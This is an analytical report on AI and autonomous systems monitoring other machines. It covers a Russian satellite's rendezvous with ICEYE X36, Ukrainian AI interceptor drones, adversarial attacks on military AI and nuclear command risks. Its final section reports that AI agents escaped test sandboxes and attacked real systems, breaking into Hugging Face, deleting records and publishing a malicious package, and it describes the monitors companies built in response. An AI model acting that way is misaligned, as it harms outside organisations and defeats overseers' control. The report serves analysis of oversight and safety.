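On 17 April 2026 a Russian rocket carried six military satellites, Kosmos-2609 to Kosmos-2614, into orbit. Tom's Hardware's *Russian military satellite closes from 200 miles to 3 miles* reports that in May most of them turned their orbits by about 0.8 degrees to match the plane of X36. On 26 May Kosmos-2609 passed within 2.5 kilometres of X36. Kosmos-2612 was one of the four satellites the US Space Force spoke of, according to Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite*. COMSPOC told Supercluster that Kosmos-2614 came no closer than 43 kilometres to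 X36 on 29 May.

ICEYE later moved its satellite, and the Russian craft manoeuvred again. At that stage McDowell saw no sign that they were trying to keep a steady, short distance from X36. The orbital planes drifted apart over the summer. By 30 September, Kosmos-2612's plane was off by about 0.24 degrees, enough to carry the satellite up to 28 kilometres to either side of its target.

Between that day and 16 October, Kosmos-2612 fired its thrusters several times. The largest reported burn, on 12 October, changed its velocity by 27.9 metres per second, according to UNIAN's *Критичні 26 метрів* ("A critical 26 metres"). By the formula above, closing a gap of 0.24 degrees takes about 32 metres per second, so most of that burn probably turned the orbital plane and a smaller part adjusted the height. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that analysts at the American firm Integrity ISR reached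 a similar conclusion, that the burn had almost aligned the two planes.

In the last stretch of its approach, on 15 and 16 October, Kosmos-2612 went from more than 320 kilometres behind X36 to about 5 kilometres away. It could have done so by flying some 2.5 kilometres lower for a day, which would have required a velocity change of less than 3 metres per second. According to Fakti.bg's *Russian satellite came dangerously close to ICEYE-X36*, LeoLabs found that Kosmos-2612 first held a position 2 to 3 kilometres away and then passed in front of and behind the American satellite.

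How close it came is disputed. Besides LeoLabs, the estimates come from the Dutch satellite watcher Marco Langbroek, the satellite-imaging company Vantor, two open tracking websites, and the news agency AFP, whose analysis appears in The Straits Times' *Russian satellite dangerously nears European spacecraft supporting Ukraine’s military*.

| Date in October | Distance | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
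| 17 | 4.8 km | LeoLabs' tracking | Kommersant |
| 17 | 1–2 km, and by night a few hundred metres or less | Langbroek, from public orbital data | Kommersant, Tom's Hardware |
| 17 (date of report) | 1.02 km | Photograph by Vantor | Fakti.bg |
| Weekend of 17–18 | About 500 m, perhaps less at times | LeoLabs' tracking | Fakti.bg |
| 18 | Within 100 m | AFP's analysis of tracking data | The Straits Times |
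| 19, at 16:07 UTC | 26 m | Open tracking websites | UNIAN |

Some of these figures are compatible, because the distance between the satellites kept changing. The 26-metre figure is the least reliable. UNIAN takes it from the website SatelliteMap.space, while The Insider cites services including Orbital Radar. Orbital Radar calculates from published orbital elements, which are accurate to about a kilometre and so cannot support an estimate of 26 metres. If SatelliteMap.space uses the same elements, the agreement between the two sites is not independent confirmation. The timing is also odd, because the satellites were separating on 18 October according to LeoLabs, and AFP put them several kilometres apart on the morning of the 19th, hours before the supposed closest point.

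LeoLabs' 500 metres is the best supported estimate, since the company used its own radars and expressed high confidence in the figure. The true minimum is unknown, as RMF24's *Rosjanie mieli zbliżyć się na 500 metrów. Niebezpieczne manewry w Kosmosie* ("The Russians reportedly came within 500 metres. Dangerous manoeuvres in space") makes clear. We don't need the exact distance to judge whether the approach was deliberate, because no plausible accident would match another satellite's plane, height and period within three weeks. But if a rule set a minimum distance of, say, 200 metres, nobody outside the two operators could show whether Russia had broken it.

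McDowell believes this was the first rendezvous in low orbit between two working satellites without one owner's approval. Burt's account of 2025 may describe an earlier case, in which a Russian craft flew around an American satellite to survey it. Whether it counts depends on how closely the smaller craft matched the orbit of the American satellite, USA 326, and the United States does not publish that orbit.

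### What the approach was for

At the United Nations on 21 October, the United States accused Russia of recklessness. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, called the satellite's behaviour threatening and "consistent with on-orbit weapons operations", according to Defense News' *‘The West can’t stop me’* (2026). LeoLabs, whose data supported much of the public case, said the manoeuvres showed an ability to inspect, shadow or interfere with a spacecraft but did "not establish hostile intent".

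The two statements are compatible. "Consistent with" is a weak standard, because the same flight path is also consistent with photography, eavesdropping or an operator's wish to be noticed. A LeoLabs vice-president still called the event the most advanced and potentially dangerous approach of its kind recorded in low orbit, according to the Russian site 72news.

Clayton Swope, a space security analyst at CSIS, went further than LeoLabs. He told AFP that there was no benign reason for Kosmos-2612 to come so close. He also told a panel that Russia probably wanted to direct some kind of energy at X36, though he said it was impossible to confirm that Kosmos-2612 carried a weapon. His argument has some support, because McDowell thought 50 kilometres was close enough for Kosmos-2558 to take detailed pictures. But a smaller camera needs to be closer, and so does an antenna for picking up faint signals.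 Companies that inspect debris go even closer just to take photographs.

Germany's space commander, Major General Michael Traut, described a harm that does not depend on intent. In Arab News' *Russian satellite activity raises concerns for Starlink, German space commander says*, published shortly before the October rendezvous, he said the Russian craft was "chasing" the ICEYE satellite in May and warned that such tactics could shorten the working lives of commercial satellites without any direct attack. In his hypothetical example, a Russian satellite drifts into the path of Starlink, SpaceX's communications network, and breaks up, and Starlink satellites burn fuel to avoid the pieces. ICEYE had already used a little of X36's fuel when it moved the satellite.

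Russia has not explained the manoeuvre. Eckel reports in *US Accuses Russia Of ‘Deliberately Reckless’ Move With Military Satellite Flyby* that Russia's representative at the UN called the American claims "absurd" and accused the United States of aggressive military ambitions in space, without addressing what Kosmos-2612 had done. Moscow was more direct in 2022, when a foreign ministry official warned that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space could become a legitimate target for retaliation. That warning, made in a speech, is better evidence of hostility than anything in the orbital data.

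*Checkmate?*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that no country has destroyed or physically interfered with another state's satellite, though open-source data suggest that Russia can fire projectiles in space. RUSI considered an attack on X36 unlikely but noted that one could come with little warning. The rate of hostile approaches is therefore zero if "hostile" means a physical attack, though the number of approaches is small. The rate may be high if "hostile" means spying or intimidation, but nobody can calculate it because operators rarely disclose the purpose of an approach.

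As of late October, there were no reports of damage to X36. Langbroek cautioned that if it had failed, it would have been difficult to attribute the failure to Kosmos-2612. A jammer or laser may leave no debris, and satellites also break down on their own.

David (2026) reports in *Russia’s “Cat-and-Mouse” Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite* that, after another burn on 18 October, Langbroek wrote that the satellite might be leaving or setting up a new approach. Swope suggested that Vladimir Putin might have paused the operation because President Trump had eased economic restrictions on Russia two days earlier. That is a guess based on the timing, and the ground crew may simply have finished what they planned to do.

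By 21 October Kosmos-2612 was flying at X36's height again, about 400 kilometres behind. From there it could return to X36 within a few days using very little fuel. Integrity ISR also expected two more satellites from the April launch to line up with another ICEYE satellite, X37, and thought an approach could follow within weeks.

### The same skills with the owner's consent

Companies are developing these manoeuvres for repair and debris removal. In October 2025, in a mission called Remora, a spacecraft built by the American company Impulse Space flew to within 1,250 metres of an older one from the same company. Bergin (2025) describes the process in *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space*. A single lightweight camera photographed the target, software from the company Starfish Space used the pictures to estimate the target's relative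 position, and a second program planned a path and fired the thrusters. These steps repeated without human involvement.

The two companies kept the mission secret until December. Starfish intends to use its software on a craft called Otter, which would inspect, refuel, repair and remove satellites (Wall, 2025, *Surprise! 2 private spacecraft rendezvous in orbit on newly revealed 'Remora' mission*). Otter's customers include the US Space Force. Impulse owned both spacecraft, so Remora harmed nobody, but it is an example of a peaceful approach made without public notice. It also shows that the equipment can be small. LeoLabs thought Kosmos-2612 must have complex sensors on board, but Remora needed only one camera, at a somewhat greater distance.

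ADRAS-J, a spacecraft from the Japanese company Astroscale, launched in February 2024 and approached a spent Japanese rocket stage that had been in orbit since 2009. The stage had no working electronics or navigation aids to assist the approach. ADRAS-J photographed it from about 50 metres and came within about 15 metres in November 2024. The spacecraft's collision-avoidance system then detected a problem with its orientation relative to the stage and backed it away without waiting for a controller's order.

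Japan's space agency had commissioned the inspection, so the target's owner had agreed to it, although the target itself did nothing to assist the approach. On radar, the flight would have looked much like an approach to somebody else's satellite. It was acceptable because of a contract and a public explanation, which orbital data doesn't show.

Astroscale also works for armed forces. In 2025 Japan's defence ministry hired it to develop a prototype of a manoeuvrable military satellite. Engineers can move between the two markets fairly easily because their skills apply in both.

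The US Space Force designed the VICTUS HAZE exercise to practise a faster, military version of inspection. In April 2024 it hired two companies, Rocket Lab and True Anomaly, to supply one spacecraft each. Under the plan, one craft acts as a suspicious new satellite, the other launches at short notice to inspect it, and they later swap roles. True Anomaly markets its craft, Jackal, as an autonomous vehicle. The first two Jackals, launched in March 2024, failed before they could attempt a rendezvous, so at that point the company had not demonstrated this autonomy.

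Allies have used close approaches to build trust. Samson and Brett record that Britain and France have each carried out cooperative ones with the United States. These show that the manoeuvre can be safe when both operators share their plans, but not that rivals would share theirs.

### Bodyguards, and weapons already in orbit

More governments want satellites that can respond when another satellite approaches. Germany is developing inspector satellites, and Traut told Reuters that it is also considering weapons in orbit that could disrupt hostile activity without destroying the target. India has reportedly been planning bodyguard satellites since a foreign satellite came within about a kilometre of one of its own in 2024. Shield Space is still planning its swarm, which it promises would act without contact from the ground.

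A bodyguard satellite is easier to interpret than an inspector because it has to stay near the satellite it protects. If it keeps to its own country's satellites, its position fits a defensive purpose. But when a foreign spacecraft approaches, the bodyguard must move toward it, and the spacecraft's owner will see a worrying, unannounced approach. If both countries have automated their responses, each could treat the other's defensive move as the start of an attack.

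In September 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the US Air Force, told a conference near Washington that the United States had deployed "on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend its forces against hostile action, as Eckel reports. That wording leaves unclear whether the weapons jam, dazzle or strike, and how many there are. Mallory Stewart, a former senior arms control official at the State Department, responded that the admission did not mean the United States had suddenly weaponised space, because an arms race there had been under way for years.

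Russia's representative at the UN used Meink's statement to answer the complaint about Kosmos-2612. The statement also shows how little tracking reveals about payloads. Foreign governments and amateurs had presumably been watching some of these spacecraft for a while, but the public learned that they were weapons only because an official said so.

### Whether software was doing the flying

Tracking data are even less help in determining whether AI controls a satellite, because a thruster firing looks the same from the ground whether a person or a program ordered it. Almost all evidence of autonomy comes from operators, who tend to publicise it when selling a service but not when the satellite is secret.

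| Case | Onboard autonomy documented? |
|---|---|
| Kosmos-2612, Kosmos-2558 and the Luch satellites | No |
| GSSAP | No |
| Shijian-21 | No |
| Remora | Yes: software turned camera images into thruster firings |
| ADRAS-J | Yes, in part: the craft broke off an approach by itself |
| VICTUS HAZE | Autonomy advertised for one of the two craft |
| Shield Space's swarm | Planned only |

Kosmos-2612 probably had some automatic control. A satellite in low orbit is in range of any one ground station for only minutes at a time, so staying within a few hundred metres of another craft for days would be risky if every correction had to wait for the next contact. But ordinary feedback control, the kind that keeps an aircraft level, could make many of those corrections. Controllers in Russia could have planned the larger burns, which were days apart.

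The clearest documented cases of autonomous approach are therefore peaceful ones, in which the target's owner had agreed. These cases are weak evidence of who has the technology, because military operators have no reason to describe theirs. To learn whether an approaching satellite could decide on its own when to strike, a government would need information from the operator, a spy or an inspection of the software before launch.

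## Battlefield reports and defence studies: machines against machines

Ukrainian companies disclose far more about the software in their interceptor drones than satellite operators do about their own software, partly because Ukraine hopes to become a large arms exporter. The companies' accounts show fairly clearly which steps software handles when one machine attacks another, but they are less reliable about how well the software works.

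### Which steps the software handles

*Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* ("Ukraine uses AI to shoot down Russian drones"), a New York Times report by Varenikova in Spanish translation, describes a test flight of SkyFall's P1-SUN Long interceptor. A pilot flew it up by hand. The AI marked a decoy with a green square on his screen, and he steered until he could see the decoy's outline clearly. Once he had told the software to follow the decoy, he let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, he pressed a button to send it into the decoy.

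MaXon, a start-up founded early in 2025, makes the technology that Ukraine's defence minister credited with automating 95% of an interception. The operator watches targets move on a screen, picks one and orders the strike. The system then takes over, flies to the Shahed, recognises it and hits it. According to Varenikova, it cannot yet launch on its own, but SkyFall is testing a system that would launch as soon as radar detected an attack.

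| Step | SkyFall's P1-SUN Long, as demonstrated | MaXon's system, as the minister described it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Person | Person |
| Flight towards the target | Person | Software |
| Recognising the target | Software, then the pilot looks | Software |
| Following the target | Software | Software |
| Order to strike | Person, at close range | Person, before the software takes over |

The 95% figure does not reflect the difference in the last row. SkyFall's pilot gives the final order after seeing the target through the interceptor's camera, whereas MaXon's operator apparently gives it before the camera has found anything. If the moving dot on the MaXon operator's screen is a light aircraft, the last safeguard is the software's ability to recognise it.

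Ukraine also uses AI in guns that shoot at drones. Some uncrewed ground vehicles carry machine guns and use AI to spot small quadcopters. More than a dozen robotic turrets near Kyiv fire clouds of shrapnel into the path of jet-powered drones on their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026).

### Why jamming encourages autonomy

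If a jammer cuts the radio link in the last few seconds of an attack, a remotely piloted drone will probably miss, but one that recognises its target through its own camera can still hit it. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to steer towards a match. He says the software does not understand the situation as an operator would.

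Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the pilot, and that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose. An expert told UNN that he still expects operators to guide a drone to the right area before it searches alone. He warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without contact could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

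Jamming is an awkward case for rules that favour reversible methods. It destroys nothing by itself, and the American directive on autonomous weapons treats it more leniently than explosives. But the more armies jam, the more reason their opponents have to build drones that nobody can call back.

Links also fail for other reasons. SkyFall's pilots can steer an interceptor from another city or even another country, but only over a stable internet connection. In late October, Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported that connection problems had set back Ukraine's air defences.

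### What the success rates measure

Published success rates cover different things. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) gives the defence ministry's overall rates. *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (UNN) gives the September rates, and *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV, 2026) gives the air force's best result against jet-powered drones. *Ukraine's cheap interceptor drone, nicknamed 'the little bird,' is knocking Russian Shaheds* (OKDiario) reports SkyFall's claim for its own interceptor.

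| Period | Target | Share stopped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Russian air attacks overall | 80.2% | Kossov |
| March 2026 | Russian air attacks overall | 90% | Kossov |
| September 2026 | Conventional Shaheds | Over 90% | UNN |
| September 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | About 55% | UNN |
| Reported on 30 September 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 84% | NV |
| Not stated | Shaheds attacked by the P1-SUN | 80–100% | OKDiario |

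Every row except the last counts all kinds of defence, including missiles and jamming. According to UNN's headline, interceptors stopped more than half of the jet-powered drones, but the figure in its text includes drones that electronic warfare suppressed. The 84% is for an unusually good day, so it does not contradict the 55% for the whole month.

None of these rates isolates AI's contribution, which was probably small when SkyFall gave its figures. The company told Varenikova in June that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November, among thousands of interceptions. SkyFall also reported that month a total of more than 3,500 interceptions in six months, so even 100 AI-assisted strikes would be less than 3% of the total.

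No one outside Ukraine has confirmed the MaXon system's results, and TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones capables de traquer* ("Ukraine has already tested in combat its first drones able to hunt") notes that no independent technical evaluation is public. It adds that Russia keeps modifying its drones, and that decoys, civilian aircraft and friendly drones may share the sky with them. Past success against Shahed drones is therefore weak evidence that the system will work against modified versions.

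A good interception rate can fall quickly when drones get faster, as has already happened. Russia launched about 450 drones with speeds of 240 to 500 kilometres per hour in June and about 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*. An ordinary Shahed flies at less than 200 kilometres per hour. When Ukraine's military tested new interceptors in July, many were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres per hour, and some crashed into fields and forests. That account relies on two unnamed sources, but it is more credible than most wartime claims because it is unfavourable to Ukraine.

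### From drones to people

A human pilot can already fly an interceptor into a lorry. For the software to do so, its recognition model would need to be trained on lorries instead of Shaheds. It would also have to pick out targets against fields and buildings, which is harder than against the sky, and dive at them instead of chasing them. The same camera and processor would probably work. The P1-SUN Long's warhead, at about 0.8 kilograms, might not stop an armoured vehicle but could easily kill a person.

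SkyFall already has much of the software. During the visit that Varenikova describes, the company also tested AI aiming on small attack drones. The software adjusted a pilot's rough aim onto a van moving among trees. Staff then walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers, and the system locked on to a colleague with the call sign "Forest" and waited for the pilot's order. The test shows that the human check on attacking people is now, as Varenikova puts it, more an ethical limit than a technological one. It does not prove that an interceptor could quickly switch roles, because these were different drones. The main remaining technical difficulty is telling friendly troops from enemy ones, and an attacker who does not care about that distinction does not need to solve it.

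According to InternetUA's *Новий український дрон сам знаходить ціль* (2026) ("New Ukrainian drone finds its target by itself"), SkyFall's AI runs on a standard processor without an expensive graphics card, and the company can update the neural network remotely while the drones are in service. An inspector would therefore learn little from the hardware, and even one who examined the software and found that it recognised only Shaheds could not vouch for it after the next update.

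Hardware can sometimes reveal that a drone was autonomous. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* reports that the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial computer for running AI on small devices, and had no parts for remote piloting. Without those parts, nobody could have steered it at the end of its flight. But the same chip could be used in a delivery robot, and it does not show what the software was programmed to detect.

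War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes this as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. That overstates the weapon's autonomy, because people sent the drone to the area and, according to the Ukrainian account, programmed the kind of object it should hit. The software then chose the particular object.

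### Weapons that may attack only autonomous weapons

One response is to permit AI weapons that defend against other AI weapons but cannot attack people. A country could protect itself with such weapons without giving its neighbours a new reason to fear for their soldiers or civilians. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that AI researchers scrutinise proposals for defensive systems that could target lethal autonomous weapons "(but not humans)". They called their discussion exploratory and did not endorse any design.

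The same work lists four conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed, and today's interceptors do badly on all of them. The first is a clear line between permitted and forbidden weapons, but for interceptors that line would depend on software that the maker can rewrite remotely. The second is that the weapon seems more horrible than useful, but interceptors are very useful and save lives. The third is that states can check one another's compliance, which the hardware does not allow. The fourth is that the agreement needs few members, but a P1-SUN costs about $1,000 and many countries could build something like it.

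Permitted targets are also hard to define. An ordinary Shahed flies to coordinates entered beforehand, and operators can redirect some of the jet-powered drones in flight, so neither is clearly an autonomous weapon. An interceptor could not detect from the outside whether a person or a program was steering its target. A workable rule would have to permit attacks on any uncrewed aircraft, including the reconnaissance drones that might monitor a ceasefire.

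Brundage and colleagues mention a more promising option in a footnote, limiting physical characteristics such as range, payload and endurance, which inspectors can measure. The P1-SUN Long operates up to about 34 kilometres from its launch point and flies for up to 17 minutes, so a country that kept such interceptors well back from a border could show that they did not threaten its neighbour's cities. However, a limit on range would not protect people near the launch site. An interceptor that carried no explosive and instead rammed its target or caught it in a net would come closer to the original idea, but it would be somewhat less effective.

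The idea is more useful as a policy a government adopts for itself. An army could train its interceptors only on aircraft, lock out strikes near the ground and punish anyone who removed the lock. These measures would reduce accidents even if no foreign government could confirm that the army was following them.

### Attacks on the AI itself

Shooting down a drone is only one way to defeat it. An adversarial attack tries to make an AI system fail or err by manipulating its inputs, data or software. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, sorts such attacks by what they damage:

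- Integrity: the system gives wrong answers, because someone has corrupted the data it learned from or altered what its sensors receive.
- Confidentiality: the attacker learns how the system works or what data trained it, which can help in planning other attacks.
- Availability: the system stops working when someone needs it, for example because it has lost its links or its computers.

Degrading military AI need not involve hacking. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists electronic warfare and physical damage to data centres, cables and satellites among the ways to do it.

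Specialists disagree about how easy the subtler attacks are. Saltini argues that they often take less expertise and money than building the system they target, and that making AI more resistant often reduces its performance. But in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI and found many of them infeasible, because the attacker would need to know too much about the system and would often have no practical way to deliver the attack. Both may be right, because cutting a link takes much less knowledge of a model than designing a pattern that blinds it. Military AI has also changed a great deal since the 2022 study.

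Bad data can do harm even without an attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system combined secret signals intelligence with public information, which anyone can add to, so an adversary could try to cause such an incident on purpose. Analysts were involved throughout, which supports the warning in IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* that corrupt data can lead to a wrong decision to use force even when a human is formally in control.

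### RAND Europe's study of strategic stability

*Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, which RAND Europe published in September 2026 for Britain's foreign ministry, examines how these attacks could affect relations between states, whereas most research on them examines whether they work. The study analyses five scenarios in which someone attacks AI that supports armed forces or critical national infrastructure. Another RAND study for the same ministry, *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by using force.

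The study finds that Britain's defences would be less credible to allies and adversaries if its AI were vulnerable, or if they merely believed it was. A rival could therefore gain by spreading doubts about a system it could not defeat. On escalation, RAND finds that these attacks may shift the balance towards offence. An attack on conventional communications could also accidentally hit nuclear ones where the two share equipment.

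The findings on trust and attribution are the most relevant to machines that monitor other machines. AI systems often fail without any interference, so a government whose system fails in a crisis may be unable to tell a fault from an attack. If it suspects an attack, it may not know who was responsible, especially as the tools for such attacks spread to non-state groups. It could blame a rival for a fault in its own software, or dismiss sabotage as a malfunction.

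Scenarios can show that such a chain of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. The Atlantic Council study, conducted with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, is less alarming. It drew on interviews, a workshop and its own scenarios, and concluded that military AI brings no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability and that escalation depends on what an attack damages and how many people it kills, whether or not AI is involved. When workshop participants considered a swarm of AI-enabled drones attacking the Baltic region, they preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to physical strikes, and ruled out using a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics.

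The two studies still agree on the central difficulty, which is that foreign interference can be hard to distinguish from system failure. They differ mainly in emphasis. The Atlantic Council argues that if an attack visibly destroys something, its effects will drive the response. RAND is more concerned about invisible damage whose cause leaders have to guess.

RAND makes six recommendations. Governments should raise these attacks in international talks on AI, share information with allies, review significant incidents, and build expertise outside specialist technical teams. They should also make military AI and critical infrastructure more robust, with fallback plans, and agree on red lines and communication channels with adversaries.

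Fallback plans look the most dependable of these, because they help whether the cause is sabotage or a fault and don't require a rival's cooperation. Red lines are harder to enforce when nobody can prove who crossed them. Incident reviews face the trade-off Coe and Vaynman found in inspections, because a government that showed a rival how its system failed would also show it how to make the system fail again.

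### Interference with nuclear warning and command

The consequences would be worst in nuclear command, control and communications, the networks that gather early warning, connect leaders and carry launch orders. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) explain that these networks must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never otherwise. Interference could undermine either requirement. It might cause a false alarm that prompts a launch, or blind a warning system and make leaders fear losing their weapons before they could use them. Leaders may have only minutes to decide, which would leave little time to find the fault.

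Keeping AI out of the launch decision does not remove the danger. Saltini describes how an attacker could corrupt an AI-enabled surveillance system that feeds information to nuclear command, so that leaders see a threat that does not exist. SIPRI (2025) adds that autonomous conventional weapons able to hunt a state's nuclear forces could make that state doubt its ability to retaliate after a first strike. A machine that tracks missile launchers or submarines might help verify a treaty, but the state being tracked could see it as preparation for such a strike.

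It is unclear whether leaders would trust a compromised system too much or too little. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. In Wehsener and colleagues' tabletop exercise, however, players gave less weight to advice from machines than from people. Such distrust would make leaders less likely to act on a false alarm but could also lead them to ignore a true one. It also helps an attacker who is merely suspected of poisoning data, because leaders who doubt all their information may be unable to decide anything.

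*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers a way to reconcile these results by arguing that confidence in a technology often does not match its real effectiveness, being too high in some periods and too low in others. One exercise with a particular group of players is therefore weak evidence of how officials will behave once they have used such systems for years.

Saltini wants states to keep AI out of critical nuclear command functions and to preserve the ability to return to manual control. Wehsener and colleagues think a full arms control regime for AI faces considerable obstacles. They recommend smaller steps to build confidence, including pledges to renounce or limit AI in certain weapons, shared standards, training for policymakers, and better crisis hotlines. RAND's *Implications of the future information environment for the UK's nuclear strategy* (2026)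 calls for tools that let British officials check information against several sources.

A pledge to keep AI out of launch decisions would be useful, but outsiders could hardly verify it, and it would not cover the surveillance systems that inform those decisions. Independent sources of warning help even if a rival breaks the pledge. Two sensors that rely on the same AI model are not truly independent, however, because both could make the same mistake.

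### Testing one's own AI for weaknesses

Armed forces can attack their own systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does, a practice called red-teaming. An Atlantic Council report on military AI urges testing under battlefield conditions that the AI never encountered in training. Such tests reveal ways to make a system fail, some of which will also work on other countries' systems. Zhang and colleagues found that lack of knowledge was a major obstacle for attackers, and testing supplies that knowledge.

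How much carries over from one system to another depends on how similar they are. Researchers have found that an input that fools one image-recognition model often fools others trained for the same task. Militaries also buy from the same commercial suppliers. The Russian drone, for example, had an Nvidia computer. A government that discovers a flaw in a widely used component can report it, which helps its rivals as well, or keep it secret and leave its own forces exposed.

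Sharing data between allies creates a related risk, because if someone corrupts part of the data, each ally's systems could learn the same error. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks.

A ban on developing attacks against AI would also forbid much of the testing that makes military AI safer. An outside observer could not easily tell a red team from a unit preparing for war, since both would run the same attacks on similar models. A rule against using such attacks on another state's systems would allow this testing, but victims would still have to show that a failure was an attack before they could accuse anyone of breaking the rule.

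## Company practice and incidents: AI that watches and stops AI agents

AI companies also test their models by having them attack computer systems. In a common test, an agent tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic extended such attacks to other organisations' real systems. Both companies have since expanded the AI they use to monitor their own agents. Most evidence about the incidents and the remedies comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish, although some of their disclosures are unflattering enough to be credible.

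### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's most serious incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but in July they got past the controls and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to tasks that appeared impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the correct answers by the time of the break-in, which did not improve their scores.

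According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The company had several earlier chances to act.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp how significant this was |
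| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of a shared service | Took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because it did not know |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence of the break-in | Stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

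The decision of 27 June is the clearest example of a missed danger. The tool worked, and staff connected its alert to the right test but let the test run. A pause would have delayed some research and might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents reached the internet again just one day after OpenAI made its July fixes and resumed testing.

Even the owner of AI agents can fail to find them all. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down every job that used the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. Nuclear inspectors had similar trouble with undeclared sites, even though buildings are easier to find than AI agents.

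Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth among transcripts that its first search had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the tests. According to its instructions, Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

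Anthropic describes incidents involving three of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. However, when Anthropic re-ran parts of that episode, the model usually carried on.

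An AI inspector of computer systems would need the skills these tests measure. A shared name or a wrong network setting was enough to make agents use those skills on strangers' systems, and none of their instructions listed which systems they were allowed to target.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. A company's first account of an incident can therefore be too favorable to its own model, even if the company is honest.

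AI models have also acted without permission during government tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol also used real outside services without permission during the institute's testing, and that the institute discovered this on 28 July after security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. A public inspectorate for AI would probably run similar tests, so it would need its own way to contain and stop the models it was inspecting.

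### From reviewing agents to stopping them

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed their sessions only after they had ended, so it could not interrupt them. OpenAI had other monitors for training runs, but none covered the July tests.

OpenAI now checks agents while they work. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains them in more detail. Simple classifiers screen a model's internal activity and are set to miss fewer problems, even if that means some false alarms. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to check the evidence. The investigator needs the whole record because,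 as OpenAI explains, checking actions one at a time does not show where a run lasting days is heading.

OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. It has not disclosed what share of its total computing the monitoring covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

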